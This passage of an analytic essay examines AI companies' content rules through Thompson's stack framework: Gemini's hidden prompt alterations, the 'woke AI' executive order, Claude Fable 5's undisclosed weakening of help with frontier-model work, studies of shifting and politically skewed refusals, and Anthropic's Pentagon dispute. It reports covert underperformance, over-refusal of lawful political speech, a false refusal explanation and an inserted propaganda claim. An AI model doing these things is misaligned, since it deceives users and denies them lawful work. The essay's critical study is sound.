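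The objection does show that users can leave over a fault only if they notice it, so it is much stronger against hidden alterations than against refusals. It does not put Gemini lower in the stack or mean that Google must draw whatever is legal, but it is a good reason for Google to tell users when it adds to their requests.

The verdict is harsher if Google sells the same behaviour to other companies. Suppose a museum builds a history app on an image model bought through Google Cloud. Google is then in the middle of the stack, where editorial choices belong to the customer. If the model adds ethnic variety that the museum did not ask for and cannot switch off, Google has overridden one of those choices, and visitors will blame the museum.

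Whether anything like this could have happened in 2024 depends on whether the fault was in the Gemini app or the model it used. Raghavan described the app as separate from Google's underlying models and wrote that its image feature ran on one of them, Imagen 2. If the app added the instruction about ethnicity, as the extracted text suggests, a developer who sent requests straight to Imagen 2 would not have received it. But Raghavan also wrote that "the model" had become too cautious, which may mean the fault was in the model itself. The investor Daniel Gross told Thompson that the last material used in training has a large effect on a model's political leanings, and that developers can easily bias it by accident. A fault introduced that way would also affect developers who used the model directly.

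### The order against "woke AI"

The United States government also buys these models, and on 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on which ones it may buy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives three examples of the problem without naming any company. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while doing so for other races. A third generated a statement that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

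The first two closely match the complaints about Gemini. According to the order, the first model behaved as it did because its developer had trained it to put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy, whereas Raghavan had attributed Gemini's failure to a reasonable aim that Google applied too widely.

The order tells agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must include these terms, and a vendor that fails to correct a violation within a reasonable time must pay for removing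 its model.

If Gemini's hidden instruction was genuine and counted as ideological, it would have broken the neutrality principle largely because it was hidden. The order lets vendors satisfy that principle by disclosing a system prompt or similar documents. A published instruction might have passed, although the pictures of popes would still have failed on historical accuracy. The order uses pictures as its leading examples but defines a large language model as one that generates text.

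The order fits Thompson's framework reasonably well. It says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, and when the government chooses one product over another as a buyer, it is using the remedy Thompson recommended. But the government is such a large buyer that a developer who wants federal contracts may find it simplest to train one model to the government's preferences and sell it to everyone. This is close to Thompson's 2021 worry that the strictest government would set the rules for everyone.

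So far, the detailed rules have mainly required paperwork. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies in December to collect a vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, user guidance and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies that want more can ask for system prompts, bias test results and the kinds of output that filters block, which would cover refusals. Vought acknowledged that resellers may know less about a model than its developer, and asked them to disclose any controls they have added. The guidance applies to image tools only "where practicable" and expires after two years unless the White House renews it. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance does not prohibit agencies from buying any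 particular model.

Agencies have since put the order into contracts in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, published draft terms that drew objections from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others. They objected to the phrase "unbiased AI principles", among other things, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), that phrase has mostly gone, and so has the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually.

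The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. The clause overrides a contractor's policies or terms of service where they conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA has not yet made the clause a formal regulation.

The Pentagon has kept more of the original language. In a memo of 20 October, it gave its buyers template terms for enforcing the "Unbiased AI Principles" and called compliance with the White House directives mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Buyers may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, so a developer selling one model across the government could face several versions of the neutrality requirement.

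## Should AI companies refuse only what is illegal, and by published rules?

The government can write its own terms into a contract, but most customers have to accept the model maker's rules. Under Thompson's framework, a company in the middle of the stack should publish those rules in advance, keep them close to the law, and avoid imposing one country's limits on everyone else. Disputes in 2025 and 2026 tested AI companies on all three requirements.

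### A limit that users could not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. The launch announcement listed three kinds of request that an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic said it would tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered.

A fourth restriction appeared only in the system card, a 319-page technical document about the model. If someone asked for help building frontier language models, for example with the software or chips for training them, Fable would give less effective help without telling them. According to the passage reproduced in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Anthropic could do this by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or retraining a small part of it.

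Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also work on people who ignored the terms.

In one sense Anthropic did publish its rule, which is more than Google appears to have done with Gemini's hidden instruction. But it fell short on due process, because users can't challenge a decision they don't know about. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), which also tried to give Anthropic's side, pointed out that users had helped improve earlier filters by reporting harmless requests that Anthropic had blocked. A hidden limit would end those reports, and Anthropic could widen it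 without outsiders noticing. Several AI safety researchers told the essay's author that they couldn't tell whether their own work would trigger the limit, so they hesitated to use Fable for any of it. The loss of trust could therefore spread well beyond 0.03% of traffic.

The essay's best argument for secrecy was that people trying to evade a visible block can tell when they have failed. But its author was puzzled that Anthropic had not also hidden its blocks on cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous.

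Nathan Lambert, who had put base models in Thompson's infrastructure zone, thought Anthropic was entitled to its visible restrictions even if they annoyed people. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he objected that the hidden restriction misled users and looked more like an attempt to protect a market lead than a safety measure. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that a leading lab worried about the pace of AI should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Anthropic had done the opposite. Ramzanali and Rajan's proposed neutrality rule addresses a similar concern.

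By 11 June Anthropic had changed course. It now routes these requests from Fable to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. A commenter on the *Thoughts* essay soon reported such a switch while checking doubtful mathematics in a machine-learning paper, a task far removed from building a frontier model. The answer was good enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without the message. Lambert praised the quick correction but said it did not fully restore trust. The restriction itself remains, so Anthropic still gives some lawful research a weaker model than the one the customer chose.

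Thompson did not mind that Anthropic wanted to avoid helping competitors. He thought the original policy showed that the company believed nobody else should build frontier models, and that it was able and willing to alter its own models silently to get what it wanted. The evidence does not fully support the first conclusion, since Anthropic's stated worry was about developers with weaker safeguards. The second is hard to dispute, because Anthropic itself had described the methods.

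He also saw a pattern of Anthropic's safety measures benefiting its business. For example, Anthropic cited safety when it said it would keep data from all use of Fable for 30 days, including use by business customers whose data it had previously promised not to keep. Thompson expected it to restrict its API further while selling more finished products directly to users. In his 2021 framework, this would move Anthropic up the stack and leave less for other companies to build on. He believed its leaders were sincere about safety, and their sincerity was part of what he feared.

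The US government also suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 over a security concern soon after the launch, which led Anthropic to disable it for all customers. But a successor, Fable 5.2, was publicly available by November.

### Looking for changes that nobody announced

Fable's users learned of the hidden limit because Anthropic disclosed it. To find changes that a company has not disclosed, someone has to send the same requests repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that does this. The researchers matched 421 topics, most of them from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and 20 from research on Chinese censorship, to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Every two weeks they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of each page, using both English and Chinese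 pages for DeepSeek. Each week they also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter for harmful text.

Because the researchers kept the same version of every page, a change in refusals had to come from the AI system or from chance. Overall refusal rates between July and September 2025 were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The drop from the older model to the newer one matched what OpenAI had said publicly. Other changes matched no announcement:

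- GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September, while GPT-5's did not rise.
- GPT-5 had refused no abortion pages before the week of 2 September, when it refused 20%. GPT-4.1 reached 30% about a week later. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication on 3 September.

Only two pages account for GPT-5's rise, so these percentages look more dramatic than they are. Dai and colleagues therefore sent some requests to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements", which it had not refused before, 75 times. Chance therefore poorly explains the refusals as a group, but the researchers had not repeated the requests before the rise, so they could not measure its size precisely. They concluded that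 abortion refusals probably increased. They could not say whether the cause was a change in OpenAI's policy or some other update, and the only link to Texas is that the dates coincide.

The difference may not matter much to a customer, because either way a product that worked in August fails in September. The model's explanation may not help. GPT-4.1 gave length as one reason for declining to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet the researchers found more than 380 cases in which it had repeated longer pages.

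Dai and colleagues estimated that weekly tests of all these models would cost about $11,180 to $14,300 a year in API fees, so outsiders can watch for open refusals fairly cheaply. But AI Watchman's refusal rates exclude subtler failures. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, for example, it once wrote instead that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. Fable's original limit would have been even harder to find, because slightly worse code does not look like a refusal.

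### "Any lawful use"

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded something very close to the legality standard. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department in January to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic already supplied Claude for classified work through Amazon's cloud and the defence contractor Palantir, but its contracts ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept all lawful uses. Amodei refused on 26 February.

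Amodei excluded autonomous weapons because he thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. Any supplier might decline to sell a product for a job the product cannot do safely. His argument about surveillance challenged the legality standard more directly. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into detailed pictures of people's lives on an enormous scale. Amodei argued that this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI's capabilities.

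Thompson replied in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* by asking what standard there could be other than laws passed by an elected Congress. He did not think Amodei, who is not elected and does not answer to the public, should decide how the military uses a model. This argument supports the legality standard, but most of the essay is about power. Thompson started from international law, which he called fake because nobody can enforce it against a strong state. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasoned that if AI is that powerful, a company that controls it could come to rival the US military, and no government will tolerate that. He argued that unless Anthropic left the final decisions to Congress and the president, it could expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

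He did not want Anthropic destroyed, and he expressed "tremendous discomfort" about AI surveillance. His remedy was new laws and stronger oversight.

The essay does not fit easily with Thompson's 2021 defence of Facebook's and Twitter's right to act on their own judgment. His question about Amodei is much closer to Angela Merkel's view that legislators should set the limits. Anthropic's place in the stack explains some of the difference, since it was supplying a component and not running a social network. But Thompson had also supported Cloudflare's removal of 8chan, even though 8chan may have broken no law. By his own standard of due process, Anthropic behaved better than Cloudflare, because its exclusions were in the contract from the start and it was the customer who asked to change them.

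Thompson even wrote that one might have hoped telecom companies would resist government surveillance as Anthropic had. These companies sit at the bottom of the stack, where his framework leaves the least room for refusal. A company that refuses to spy on its customers is still putting its conscience ahead of what the state says is lawful, though this is different from refusing to serve them.

Several replies addressed the argument from power. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, accepted that governments may well crush companies that defy them but denied that this makes their conduct acceptable. He also doubted that the argument fit this case. A government that feared private nuclear weapons would presumably regulate every AI company, whereas this one had punished a single supplier and signed a deal with OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Anthropic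 Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that Anthropic had turned down a contract term, as any owner of private property may, and had not challenged the government's power.

Wiblin agreed that the Pentagon could reasonably have ended the contract and found an easier supplier. Thompson had similarly written that one could argue the stand-off was ending as it should, with another company's model replacing Claude. The two sides were fairly close on whether a supplier may decline and a customer may leave, but they differed over whether declining gives a company control over the military.

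In a March statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei wrote that private companies should have no part in operational decisions, and that his exclusions concerned broad areas of use. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, had a good answer, which Thompson quoted with approval. Someone has to decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive", and a supplier that can enforce its own definitions gets a say in military policy. The concern is greater for a refusal trained into a model than for a contract clause, because the customer cannot argue with the model during an operation.

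Thompson's alternative offers less protection when the customer is the Pentagon, because the Pentagon is part of the government whose lawyers interpret what is lawful. He acknowledged this when he described the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, as creative in its readings of surveillance law. The legality standard works best when customer and supplier both answer to an independent authority, but here the customer can settle doubtful cases in its own favour, often in secret, and Congress may take years to respond.

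Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts have since split over this punishment. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She accepted that the military should have wide latitude in choosing its suppliers.

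On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority did not question Anthropic's motives, but reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and so could prevent it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. Bot Mutiny noted her warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and being labelled a threat.

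Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. For now, one designation is void and the other remains in force.

### When one country's law travels

In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published some evidence on Thompson's warning that global policies would follow the strictest government. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested ten models from six companies in March. The tests covered five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

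For each place, they named four targets, such as the head of state or the government as a whole, and made seven requests about each target. Two requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical poem), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two involved violence. They sent every request five times, in English, through APIs from an Australian internet address, with the cloud companies' optional filters switched off. A classifier labeled each of the 13,524 answers as a refusal or compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time on a test sample.

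The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about the restrictive places, compared with 14% for the other places. These are averages, and the rates differed widely between models, as these examples show.

| Model | Refused: permissive places | Refused: restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
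| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It wrote none against Xi Jinping, and one refusal included the explanation that it could not create such a flyer about any political leader. A user who believed this explanation would have been misled about what rule, if any, the model was following.

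The results support Thompson's concern but not quite his prediction. If companies had adopted the strictest government's rule for everyone, the models would have refused to mock King Charles as well as the King of Thailand. Instead, the models seem to protect each repressive government from criticism even outside its own country. That is still bad for free expression, and it breaks Thompson's condition for accepting separate national rules, which was that they should apply only inside the country that made them.

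It is less clear whether national law caused the pattern. The Oversight Board said it could not tell, and suggested that training data, later safety training and deliberate company policy might all contribute. Taiwan, for example, has strong protections for free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, and the two Claude models refused requests about it most often. Perhaps the models had learned to treat anything close to Chinese politics as sensitive. Some refusals also mentioned danger to protesters, which is a different reason from obeying a censor, though the user gets no answer either way. The gap did not appear in questions about opinions, where the models refused 41% for both groups of countries.

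Google's two models differed sharply from each other, so a single company-wide policy is an unlikely explanation. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash show that a company can sell a model worldwide without these refusals. The Board chose its ten places by hand and did not test users there, so the study cannot show whether a person in Bangkok would get different answers from a person in Sydney.

Social networks often handle such conflicts by hiding a post only in the country whose law forbids it. A model provider could do something similar by filtering according to the user's location, but a refusal trained into the model applies wherever the model is used. The Board wants companies to publish government demands that affect their models and to tell users which country's law is the reason for a refusal. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king when it refused to write a flyer,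 but the person asking was in Australia, where that law does not apply.
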